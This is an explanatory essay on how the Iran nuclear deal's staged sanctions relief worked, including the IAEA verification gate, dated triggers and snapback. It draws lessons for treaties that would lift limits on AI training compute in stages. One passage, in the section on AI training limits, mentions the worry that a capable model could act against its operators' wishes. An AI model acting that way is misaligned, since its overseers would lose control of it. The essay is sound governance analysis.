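# Phased sanctions relief under the Iran nuclear deal as a model for lifting limits on AI training in stages

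## The bargain in the Iran deal and the idea of a limit on AI training

Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union (EU) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), known as the Iran nuclear deal, in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection of it, and the other parties agreed to lift economic sanctions in steps. The first large step came only after inspectors had confirmed what Iran had done. Most later steps, and the end of the nuclear limits, were tied to dates. The deal "effectively is no longer in force" now that United Nations (UN) sanctions on Iran have returned, in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

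The design may also be useful outside nuclear policy. Some researchers and officials want governments or companies to agree limits on training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and such an agreement would need rules for lifting those limits. The JCPOA contains unusually detailed rules of this kind. It runs to 159 pages with five annexes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* (2022). The parties wrote in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state". That clause guards against legal claims by other governments and does not prevent anyone from studying how the deal's parts worked.

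### Uranium, plutonium and inspectors

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the lighter form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Iran does this with gas centrifuges, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes how they work. A plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into cylinders that spin at high speed. Uranium-238 is about one percent heavier, so it moves towards the wall, and the plant can draw off a stream slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them into cascades.

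Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, some research reactors use fuel at 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Low-enriched uranium is closer to weapons grade than these percentages suggest. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a chart from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, shows why by counting atoms. For every 7 atoms of uranium-235, natural uranium has 993 atoms of uranium-238. A plant must remove 860 of those to reach 5 percent, another 105 to reach 20 percent, and only 27 more to reach 90 percent. The chart puts these steps at roughly 70, 20 and 10 percent of the total effort. A state that holds a stock at 20 percent has therefore done about nine-tenths of the work, which is why negotiators argued over material far below weapons grade.

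Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. Reactors produce it as they burn uranium. A reactor that uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium, and its spent fuel contains plutonium better suited to weapons than the plutonium from ordinary light-water reactors. Iran was building a heavy water reactor at Arak. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* estimates that the reactor, as originally designed, would have made enough plutonium for about two bombs a year. To use it, Iran would have had to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel ("reprocessing"), and it had no plant for that.

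The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement, declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors. This system is weakest at detecting what a state does not declare. An Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state may sign with the IAEA, helps by giving inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2006 after the IAEA's board referred its case to the UN Security Council. Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed to apply the protocol again.

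Where a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can look for signs of hidden work across the whole country. If it is satisfied, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. Otherwise it can vouch only for declared material. This is a demanding standard. In 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them and was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared material or activities.

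Negotiators also needed a single number for how close Iran was to a weapon, and they used breakout time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) defines it as the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity, how much uranium it can feed in, and how enriched that uranium already is. The Arms Control Association puts the amount needed for one bomb at roughly 25 kilograms. It estimates that breakout time was two to three months under the restrictions in force before the JCPOA and more than twelve months under the JCPOA.

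The JCPOA lengthened the time by limiting all three quantities. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium. The deal allowed 5,060 to enrich, and it capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride or its equivalent. The Arms Control Association estimates that this stock was about a quarter of what Iran would need to enrich further for one weapon.

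The negotiators could not calculate the danger of an Iranian bomb directly, so they used breakout time as a rough stand-in. The measure assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government long judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It also leaves out the work of building the device, which US intelligence estimated in 2015 would take about a year, though Iran could have done it in parallel. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the concept had been useful for structuring the technical talks, and also "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, gave a more practical reason for the one-year target, which was that it would give other governments time to respond.

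### What each side wanted, and three kinds of sanctions

Iran wanted to end the sanctions and keep its enrichment programme. Its oil exports had fallen from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1 million, and its economy shrank by about 5 percent in 2013. *Iran* (Katzman, Kerr and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress written during the talks, describes the two sides' positions. Iran opposed any limit on centrifuge numbers because it said it would need fuel for a future fleet of reactors, and it reportedly wanted sanctions relief as soon as an agreement took effect. The United States and its partners wanted to tie enrichment capacity to Iran's practical needs, which were minimal in the near term, and to ease sanctions in stages as Iran complied.

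The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but governments disagreed about whether this covers enrichment. Iran, Germany and Japan thought it did, while the United States, Britain and France thought it did not. The negotiators never settled the question. They agreed on limits to Iran's existing enrichment programme, and on an end state in which Iran would be treated like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons.

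The preface to the JCPOA sets out each side's expectations in a separate paragraph. Iran expected the initial limits to give way to "a gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial programme. The powers expected that implementation would "progressively allow them to gain confidence" in Iran's peaceful intent. Iran's expectation required only that time pass, while the powers' depended on accumulating evidence. Both could hold for years without anyone having to choose between them, and this explains much of the later argument over the deal.

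Three authorities had imposed sanctions on Iran, and each controlled its own. From 2006 to 2010, the UN Security Council passed resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment and placing sanctions on it. The Council adopted them under the part of the UN Charter that covers threats to peace, and they bound every member state. EU sanctions bound people and companies in the EU and covered, among much else, banking, insurance, imports of Iranian oil and access to SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments.

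US primary sanctions forbid Americans to deal with Iran, while secondary sanctions target foreigners who do. A bank in Asia that handles a payment for Iranian oil may break no law of its own country, but Washington can cut it off from the US financial system, which few international banks can do without. The US wrote the same threat into law to make Iran's remaining oil customers keep reducing their purchases and hold Iran's oil money in accounts in their own countries. By 2013 Iran could not freely use about four-fifths of its roughly $100 billion in foreign reserves.

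The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Iran sanctions update* explains that most of the US relief under the JCPOA concerned secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign banks and companies for dealing with Iran. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, warned that Americans would remain broadly barred from dealing with Iran even after the main relief began. How much Iran gained would therefore depend on whether foreign banks and companies chose to do business with it.

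Power over US sanctions was also divided between the president and Congress. Almost all the sanctions laws let the president waive a sanction for a set period, and the president can undo sanctions that rest on an executive order by issuing a new order. Only Congress can repeal a sanction written into law.

### The interim deal of November 2013

The parties tried the bargain on a small scale before attempting it in full. The E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), agreed in Geneva on 24 November, was to last six months and was "renewable by mutual consent". Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. It would dilute half of its uranium hexafluoride enriched to nearly 20 percent and convert the rest to an oxide that was harder to enrich further. It would add no centrifuges, make no further advances at its two enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow, or at Arak, and give inspectors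 daily access to the enrichment sites.

In return the powers suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry, and stopped pressing Iran's remaining oil customers to buy less. They also released $4.2 billion of Iran's money from restricted accounts abroad. The White House fact sheet *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program*, issued when the deal was struck, valued the package at about $7 billion and called it "limited, temporary, targeted, and reversible".

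The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014), a reprint of the administration's statement, lists eight payments to Iran between 1 February and 20 July 2014, all of which depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments. Six were of $550 million and two were of $450 million. Iran could have the first of the smaller payments, due on 1 March, only if the IAEA confirmed that it had diluted half of the near-20 percent uranium it had promised to dilute, and the second, due on 15 April, only if it had diluted all of it. The last payment, due on the final day, required confirmation that Iran had met every commitment.

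The powers kept most of their pressure on Iran. Its oil exports stayed capped at about 1 million barrels a day, and the White House expected nearly $15 billion of oil revenue to flow into restricted accounts over the six months, which would leave Iran with more money out of reach at the end of the period than at the start.

Iran did its part. The IAEA confirmed in its final account, *Status of Iran's nuclear programme* (2016), that Iran had not enriched above 5 percent at any declared facility since January 2014, had diluted 108.4 kilograms of the near-20 percent material and had fed another 100 kilograms into conversion. In return, Iran received instalments of about $700 million a month, but the suspension of trade sanctions earned it far less than forecast. Katzman and colleagues report about $400 million from petrochemicals and cars in the first six months. They give the administration's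 forecast for the suspended trade as $2.5 billion, while the White House fact sheet had put it at $1.5 billion. The shortfall was in the part of the relief that relied on foreign companies.

The parties extended the interim deal in July 2014 and again that November, and it stayed in effect until the JCPOA replaced it in January 2016. Under the first extension, Iran got $2.8 billion for four more months, the same monthly rate as before, and agreed to further steps. According to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), Iran would make 25 kilograms of its uranium oxide enriched to 20 percent into reactor fuel, and dilute all its uranium enriched up to 2 percent, at least three tonnes, to the level of natural uranium. The IAEA later confirmed that Iran had diluted about 4.1 tonnes.

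This is decent evidence that two hostile sides can trade small payments for small steps that inspectors can check within weeks, but weaker evidence about anything larger. Both sides had much more to gain later by behaving well. The limits and the relief would also have lapsed together if either side had declined to renew, so nobody had to decide when it would be safe to end the limits.

### Limits on AI training

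A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to the parameters so that its outputs improve. A training limit restricts or bans training models above a stated size or ability. A government could impose one on companies, companies could accept one jointly, or states could write one into a treaty. People who favour such limits worry that a sufficiently able model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks, or could act against its operators' wishes, and that developers cannot yet rule this out.

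The quantity they usually propose to limit is training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of that speed achieved

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the chips run at 40 percent of that speed. The training run takes about 7 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

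Limiting compute has several advantages. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, so a rule can apply before the model exists. Ability can be tested only afterwards, and tests can miss things. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make, along with buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more able, at least among models built with similar methods. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and attaches extra duties to it. That threshold does not cap compute, but a cap could use the same count.

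Like breakout time, compute is a proxy for something harder to measure. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a cap that looks strict now may be loose a few years later.

That drift is one reason the parties to a training limit have to specify how it ends or changes. Another is that the companies and states under the limit would be giving up income and perhaps military advantage, and they are unlikely to accept that without knowing what would release them. Iran's negotiators insisted on an end state for much the same reason. The case for a limit also rests on how little is now known about what powerful models will do and how to control them, and that may change. If the agreement has no rule for responding to new knowledge, the limit will probably end when the party with the most to gain walks out. Even a good rule affects what developers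 do before the limit ends, since a developer who expects the cap to lift in two years has a strong reason to buy chips now.

A limit on AI training could end when a named body reports that stated conditions hold, on a fixed date, or by a vote. With the first, proof that the conditions hold may never come, or the body may be wrong or under pressure. Everyone can plan around a date, but it arrives whether or not the danger has passed. A vote can take account of facts nobody foresaw, but it also lets a majority, or a single holder of a veto, decide for reasons unrelated to safety. The Iran deal used inspectors' reports, fixed dates and Security Council votes in different places, so it offers some evidence for choosing among them.

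## Which steps released which sanctions

Iran, the six powers and the EU chose a trigger for each step of sanctions relief before any relief began. *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, sets out the steps in order across five named days. The table shows the plan as it stood in 2015, and later events changed what happened on the last two days.

| Day | When it arrives | Iran | UN Security Council | EU | United States |
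|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015 | The talks end | Endorses the deal and starts work with the IAEA on inspection arrangements | Receives a draft resolution endorsing the deal, and adopts it on 20 July | Endorses the resolution | Endorses the deal |
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the Security Council's endorsement, or earlier if everyone agrees | Tells the IAEA that it will apply the Additional Protocol from Implementation Day | No new step | Adopts laws ending its economic sanctions, with delayed effect | Issues waivers, with delayed effect |
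| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | The IAEA reports that Iran has completed a list of nuclear steps | Completes the list | Ends seven earlier resolutions and starts narrower restrictions | Lifts its economic and financial sanctions | Stops applying most secondary sanctions, revokes executive orders and removes names from its lists |
| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 at the latest | Eight years after Adoption Day or on the broader conclusion, whichever is earlier | Seeks ratification of the Additional Protocol | Ends its missile restrictions and asset freezes | Lifts its sanctions on arms, missiles and nuclear-related trade | Seeks repeal of the sanctions laws and removes more names |
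| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, if the old UN sanctions have not returned | No new step | Ends its resolution and closes the Iranian nuclear file | Lifts all remaining nuclear sanctions | No new step |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* required states to get the Council's approval before selling Iran major weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. That rule, a similar one on buying arms from Iran, and a travel ban on listed people were all due to end in October 2020, five years after Adoption Day, rather than on one of the five days.

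### Four kinds of trigger

Relief would begin on Implementation Day, once the IAEA had verified and reported that Iran had completed its steps. The plan set no deadline for this, so any delay by Iran would have delayed relief.

Neither Finalisation Day nor Adoption Day released any sanctions. Finalisation Day was the day the talks ended, and Adoption Day depended on a date.

Transition Day depended on a date or a finding, whichever came earlier:

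Transition Day = the earlier of 18 October 2023 and the day the IAEA reports the broader conclusion

The finding could therefore bring relief forward but not delay it. Transition Day would have arrived after eight years even if the IAEA had still been unable to rule out secret nuclear work in Iran. If the parties had written "later" instead of "earlier", relief would also have required the finding.

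The early route was also unlikely to bring relief forward by much. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), the IAEA has taken five to seven years on average to reach the broader conclusion for states with complex nuclear programmes. Counting from January 2016, that would be between early 2021 and early 2023. Iran was a harder case than most, because the IAEA would first have had to settle its questions about Iran's past weapons research. The broader conclusion also requires an Additional Protocol in force, but Iran had promised only to apply its protocol provisionally and to seek ratification on Transition Day. The early route therefore depended on Iran ratifying before it had to, or on the IAEA accepting provisional application as enough.

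The remaining UN measures would end on Termination Day, ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old sanctions had already come back. Nobody had to certify anything about Iran, and a government that objected had to act before that date.

If no one had acted, the sanctions due to end on Implementation Day would have stayed, but UN relief would still have arrived on Transition Day and Termination Day. So the deal contained one large verification gate, a step that takes effect only when a named body reports that stated conditions hold.

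That gate controlled most of the money. The Congressional Research Service found that the "overwhelming bulk" of sanctions relief came on Implementation Day. Later steps mainly covered limits on arms, missiles and nuclear-related trade, lists of sanctioned people and companies, and the permanent repeal of laws that the United States had already stopped applying. Counting gates without considering how much relief each one released therefore makes the deal look less dependent on verification than it was. Releasing so much relief at once also left the powers with much less to offer Iran in return for further evidence after January 2016.

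### Writing the law before the inspectors reported

The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July 2015, and the 90-day wait for Adoption Day began. A US law passed that spring gave Congress 60 days to review the deal and barred the president from waiving any sanctions laws in the meantime. The ban could have lasted at most 82 days, including time for a veto and an attempt to override it, so the 90-day wait was long enough to cover it. The House of Representatives voted 269 to 162 against a bill approving the deal, but opponents in the Senate could not bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote. The review ended on 17 September without Congress having approved or blocked the deal.

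On Adoption Day, 18 October, the EU and the United States both produced the legal texts that would lift sanctions, but these had no effect yet. The EU adopted its acts "with delayed application", according to its *Information Note on the lifting of EU sanctions* (2016). The US Secretary of State issued waivers that would take effect only when the Secretary confirmed that the IAEA had verified Iran's steps. The U.S. Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) describes these waivers as "contingent in nature".

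Iran then did the physical work. It had to take the core vessel out of the Arak reactor and fill its openings with concrete, and the State Department confirmed on 14 January 2016 that it had done so. The timing of the legal texts mattered because nobody could reverse that step quickly. If the EU had begun drafting only after the IAEA reported, Iran would have given up the reactor core and then waited while 28 governments negotiated the wording, and some of them might have asked for more. With the texts already adopted, Iran could read in October exactly what it would get in January, and its wait after the report lasted less than a day.

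The IAEA reported on 16 January 2016, which happened to be 90 days after Adoption Day. Each of the three authorities then needed something different to turn that report into relief:

- The Security Council needed nothing further. It had decided in July that seven earlier resolutions would end "upon receipt" of the IAEA's report. No member could veto this in January, because the vote had already taken place.
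- The EU needed one short act. Its Council, where the member governments sit, noted the IAEA's report and published a decision the same day, the only purpose of which was to confirm that the October texts now applied.
- The United States needed the Secretary of State's confirmation. The president also signed an order revoking earlier executive orders, and the Treasury removed names from its sanctions lists.

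The UN's method left the least room to reconsider, and the American one left the most. A Secretary of State who doubted the IAEA's report could have declined to confirm it, and the US waivers would not have taken effect. In 2016 the Secretary confirmed it, and the UN, the EU and the US all eased sanctions on the same day.

To qualify for relief, Iran had to ship out most of its enriched uranium, but existing UN sanctions restricted nuclear trade with Iran. The Security Council therefore exempted that export in advance, along with foreign help in converting part of the Fordow site and rebuilding the Arak reactor. It also let its sanctions committee approve other transfers that Iran needed for its first steps. Without exemptions like these, restrictions can block the work required to lift them.

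Sanctions relief began before Iran had completed all its early commitments, because the plan gave it another year after Implementation Day to finish some of the work at Fordow.

### Ended, suspended and waived

"Lifting" sanctions meant different things in the three legal systems.

The Security Council ended its seven resolutions outright, but Annex V made this "subject to re-imposition in the event of significant non-performance by Iran". That condition was the basis for snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions without a veto. On the same day, the Council replaced the broad sanctions in part with narrower ones that had end dates. States needed its case-by-case approval to sell Iran sensitive nuclear items, missile technology or major weapons, and they had to keep freezing the assets of listed people and organisations.

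EU sanctions on Iran rested on a Council Decision, which recorded what the member governments had agreed, and a Council Regulation, which implemented that agreement in rules that bound companies directly. On Implementation Day the EU deleted the economic articles of the Regulation but only suspended the matching articles of the Decision. EU law then allowed a German bank to transfer money to a bank in Tehran that was no longer on the sanctions list. The EU was to delete the suspended articles on Transition Day.

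It is hard to tell how much it helped the EU to suspend some sanctions instead of terminating them. The EU did use this option in October 2023, when it declined to delete the suspended articles. But when it brought its sanctions back in September 2025, it re-imposed all those it had "suspended or terminated", according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025), so termination had not prevented any from returning. The member governments had prepared for this on Adoption Day by declaring that they would reintroduce both suspended and terminated sanctions if Iran seriously broke the deal.

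US relief was the most provisional. President Obama revoked four executive orders in full and parts of a fifth. Statutory sanctions had to be waived, and several of the waivers lasted only 120 or 180 days. Between Implementation Day and October 2023, the latest date for Transition Day, successive administrations would have had to renew a 120-day waiver more than twenty times. If an administration let a waiver lapse, the sanction would apply again, whereas at the UN inaction favoured relief.

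The United States never promised to repeal these laws. On Transition Day it was to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate", which commits an administration to ask Congress but leaves Congress free to refuse. The administration's undertaking elsewhere in the deal not to re-impose sanctions had a similar reservation, "acting consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". After the House vote in September 2015, a firmer promise would not have been credible. Iran made a similar commitment for Transition Day, when its government would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol and its parliament would decide. Both sides could therefore delay their hardest domestic vote for up to eight years.

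### The dated steps in practice

The IAEA had not reached a broader conclusion, so Transition Day came on its fixed date, 18 October 2023. That date applied even though the United States had left the deal in May 2018 and Iran had been exceeding its nuclear limits since 2019.

The UN restrictions on Iran's missile trade ended on Transition Day without a vote, as Davenport (2023) reported in *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire*. Britain, France and Germany could not easily stop that without starting snapback, but they could keep their own sanctions, and had announced in September that they would. The UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* cites Iran's "consistent and severe non-compliance" as the reason and calls the decision "fully compliant" with the deal. The EU's legal argument was that the three governments had opened the deal's dispute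 process in January 2020 and the participants had never resolved the dispute. Russia rejected this and accused the Europeans and the United States of using the sanctions to "settle political scores".

Britain had been due to drop 84 UN and 112 British listings of people and organisations on Transition Day, as well as its arms and missile embargoes, according to the *UK Statement on Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day* (2023) from the FCDO, the British foreign ministry. The EU had sanctioned some people because the UN had listed them, so it moved their names to its own list, where the end of the UN measures did not affect them.

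The same date thus brought relief from UN restrictions but not from EU sanctions. The Security Council had written the end date into the resolution that imposed its restrictions, so they expired automatically. The EU had promised to lift its sanctions on that date, but doing so required a new legal act, which its governments chose not to adopt. The choice between automatic expiry and a promise to act therefore matters a good deal when designing a dated step.

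France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that they believed Iran to be in significant non-performance, which began the 30-day snapback period. The Council adopted no resolution to keep the relief in place, and the old UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Termination Day, planned for 18 October, depended on those sanctions not having been restored, so in the view of the European governments it did not take effect.

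Iran disagrees. Its mission to the UN holds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that all its provisions ended with it, according to *واکنش ایران به نشست شورای امنیت* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Iran. Russia and China also argue that the deal had removed all UN measures. In September 2026 they ended the Security Council's mandate for independent monitoring of the sanctions, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). Council members still disagreed then about which sanctions were in force.

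The choice of trigger partly explains why governments agreed about Implementation Day but not about Termination Day. On Implementation Day, the IAEA reported that Iran had met the condition, and every party accepted its report. Termination Day required that sanctions had not been restored through snapback, but the parties named nobody to announce whether that condition had held. Each government could therefore decide for itself whether the three European states had used snapback validly, and governments decided according to their interests.

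### Two schedules

The deal had one schedule for lifting sanctions and another for ending the limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and the two are easy to confuse.

The parties deliberately kept the schedule for sanctions relief separate from the schedule for the nuclear limits. Under the main text of the deal, the five milestone days are "without prejudice to the duration of JCPOA commitments", so no limit on Iran ended merely because a sanction did. The dates for sanctions relief ran from Adoption Day, in October 2015, while the nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day, in January 2016, unless the parties specified otherwise. Smith and Jurecic's *A comprehensive timeline of the Iran nuclear deal* (2015) counts both from Adoption Day and so has the ten-year cap on centrifuges ending in October 2025. Under the deal's own rule, the cap would have ended 90 days later, in January 2026.

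Sanctions relief began only after the IAEA verified that Iran had taken the agreed nuclear steps. But the nuclear limits lasted for set periods, mostly between eight and 25 years, and almost all of them ended by date alone. The IAEA did not have to report that Iran could safely run more centrifuges or hold more uranium. Even the broader conclusion, which could have brought Transition Day forward by years, would not have changed the end date of any major nuclear limit.

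The last sanctions were also due to end before some of the limits on Iran's nuclear program. If everything had gone to plan, the last UN and EU nuclear sanctions would have ended in October 2025, the centrifuge cap in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment level and uranium stocks in January 2031. By the time those caps expired, the powers would have had no nuclear sanctions left to trade for an extension.

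A limit on AI training corresponds to the nuclear limits, since it restricts an activity that some people consider dangerous and raises the question of when the restricted party may resume. Sanctions correspond to whatever persuades a company or a state to accept the limit. For example, a country that makes advanced chips might allow exports to another country in stages as that country admitted inspectors to its data centres. Such an agreement could closely copy the Iran deal's sanctions schedule, including its gate.

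The deal is a weaker precedent for lifting the training limit itself than it first appears, because the restrictions lifted once inspectors were satisfied were the sanctions, not the limits on Iran's nuclear program. In January 2016 the inspectors confirmed that Iran had accepted those limits, but nobody was ever going to confirm that Iran no longer needed them.

An AI agreement could still copy the gate's design by naming the body that reports, adopting the legal texts in advance and letting the report take effect without a new vote. The content of the report is harder to copy. On Implementation Day, the IAEA had to confirm finished physical work, such as centrifuges in storage and concrete in a reactor vessel. Judging whether developers can keep a larger model under control means assessing hidden dangers. That is closer to the IAEA's broader conclusion, which the parties expected to take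 years and did not require for any step.

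## How inspectors certified Iran's steps, and who could grant exemptions

Most of the sanctions relief in the Iran deal depended on one document, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), dated 16 January. The five-page report is mostly a list of the eleven groups of actions named in the deal's implementation plan, with the IAEA's confirmation that Iran had taken every one.

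### What the IAEA confirmed

By that day Iran was within the deal's caps of 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, at its main enrichment plant in Natanz and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. It held no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water. It had removed all nuclear material from Fordow and kept 1,044 centrifuges there, none enriching uranium. Inspectors verified that the concrete-filled reactor vessel at Arak could not be used for any future nuclear purpose.

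The IAEA confirmed all of Iran's steps in the same flat wording, although some were much easier to undo than others and the inspectors knew much more about some than about others.

| Kind of item | Examples | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed or disabled | The Arak reactor vessel; one test cascade at Natanz, now without rotors and with epoxy resin in its pipes | Building replacements |
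| Exported or diluted | Most of Iran's enriched uranium | Enriching more uranium |
| In storage under IAEA monitoring | Surplus centrifuges and pipework at Natanz; fuel made for the original Arak reactor | Taking the items out in view of the inspectors |
| Declared by Iran | Its stock of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows; the places that make them; its long-term enrichment plan | Nothing, if Iran had left something out |

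Other items were limits on continuing work, such as the ban on enriching uranium above 3.67 percent. A report for a single day could show only that Iran was keeping those limits on that day. The IAEA noted in a footnote that Iran was not enriching any uranium in the main Natanz plant on 16 January. Iran started again a week later.

Iran made most of its cut in enrichment capacity by putting centrifuges into storage. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016), a fact sheet from a US group that favoured the deal, reports that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and 98 percent of its uranium stock. Most of the uranium left the country. Iran sent more than 11 tons of it to Russia in late December 2015, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The surplus centrifuges at Natanz only moved to another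 hall of the same plant, where inspectors monitored them continuously. The inspectors would have noticed Iran taking them out, but Iran could have reinstalled them much faster than building new ones.

The certification was weakest for the parts Iran had to declare, which were rotor tubes and bellows. A rotor tube is the cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge, and bellows are flexible joints that connect tubes in some designs. A state with a hidden supply of both could equip a secret plant. Iran gave the IAEA an inventory, and inspectors counted and numbered the parts Iran showed them. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, in *Implementation Day Report*, pointed out that the IAEA could not tell whether the inventory was complete. They work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that was neutral on whether to implement the deal and often critical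 of how governments did so. They still accepted that the "extensive limitations on Iran's nuclear program are now in place".

Even an incomplete inventory was useful, because once inspectors had numbered every declared part, an unnumbered one found later would have been evidence of concealment. Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would be in a similar position with chips. They could count the chips in a developer's declared data centres, but they would need manufacturers' sales records to learn whether any were missing from the declaration.

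Iran finished the whole list in the 90 days after Adoption Day, probably for several reasons. Most of the work was removing equipment, which is quicker than building it, and relief could not start until Iran was done. Inspectors also had daily access to the enrichment sites under the interim deal, so they could check the work as it went on. The inspections were also cheap. According to the IAEA's next report, in February 2016, monitoring the interim deal and preparing for the JCPOA cost €15.2 million, of which all but €1 million came from voluntary contributions by 31 member states. The IAEA expected the JCPOA work to cost €9.2 million a year and had €8.8 million in hand, so the inspections depended on further voluntary contributions from governments.

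### How the IAEA closed its inquiry into past weapons work

The IAEA examined whether Iran had once tried to design a bomb in an inquiry separate from the eleven groups, with its own fixed timetable. On 14 July 2015, the day the deal was concluded, the IAEA and Iran signed a "road-map" that aimed to resolve all the outstanding questions by the end of the year. These questions covered twelve areas of suspected weapons work that the IAEA had described in 2011. Iran sent written explanations in August, the IAEA sent back questions in September, and experts from the two sides met several times that autumn.

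The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme*, issued on 2 December 2015, concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and the IAEA had no credible indications of any of it after 2009. Iran had denied that a coordinated programme ever existed.

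Iran's answers were often poor. For example, it said it had developed a type of fast-acting detonator to prevent accidents with explosives, and gave the IAEA a list of five accidents. The IAEA found that these accidents did not fit the period and had nothing to do with the detonator work. Iran later listed six more, and at least one of those did not seem to involve a detonator either.

The worst case was Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA believed Iran had installed a large cylinder in 2000 for explosives tests. The IAEA asked for access in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the main building, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. When the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, visited the building in September 2015, the cylinder was not there. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but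 the IAEA's samples contained no trace of them. The samples did contain two particles of what looked like processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The IAEA concluded that Iran's activities at the site had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

The IAEA's board still closed the matter on 15 December. The road-map required Iran to take listed actions, such as submitting documents and holding meetings, but did not require its answers to be convincing, and Iran had taken every action on schedule. Iran had also made closure a condition of going ahead with the deal. The secretary of its Supreme National Security Council said that otherwise "there is no possibility of implementing the JCPOA", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work*, which called the IAEA's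 report incomplete. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA took the same position, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4*.

This was probably a reasonable trade. The IAEA had found no sign that the work was still going on, and if the powers had insisted on a confession, they would probably have lost the limits on Iran's enrichment. But Iran had its strongest reason to answer in the months before sanctions relief, and after December 2015 it had little reason to say more. Anyone who writes a verification gate for AI should distinguish between requiring a party to answer questions and requiring the answers to satisfy the inspectors. Iran met the first condition, which is easier.

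### The Joint Commission's secret decisions

The Joint Commission handled practical problems that the negotiators had not foreseen. Its rules are in *Annex IV* of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Iran, the six powers and the EU had one vote each, and most decisions needed consensus. The Commission's work was confidential unless it decided otherwise. It could grant certain exceptions to the deal's bans, and it had a general power to "provide guidance on other implementation matters". Iran therefore had a vote on its own limits, but any other member could block a concession.

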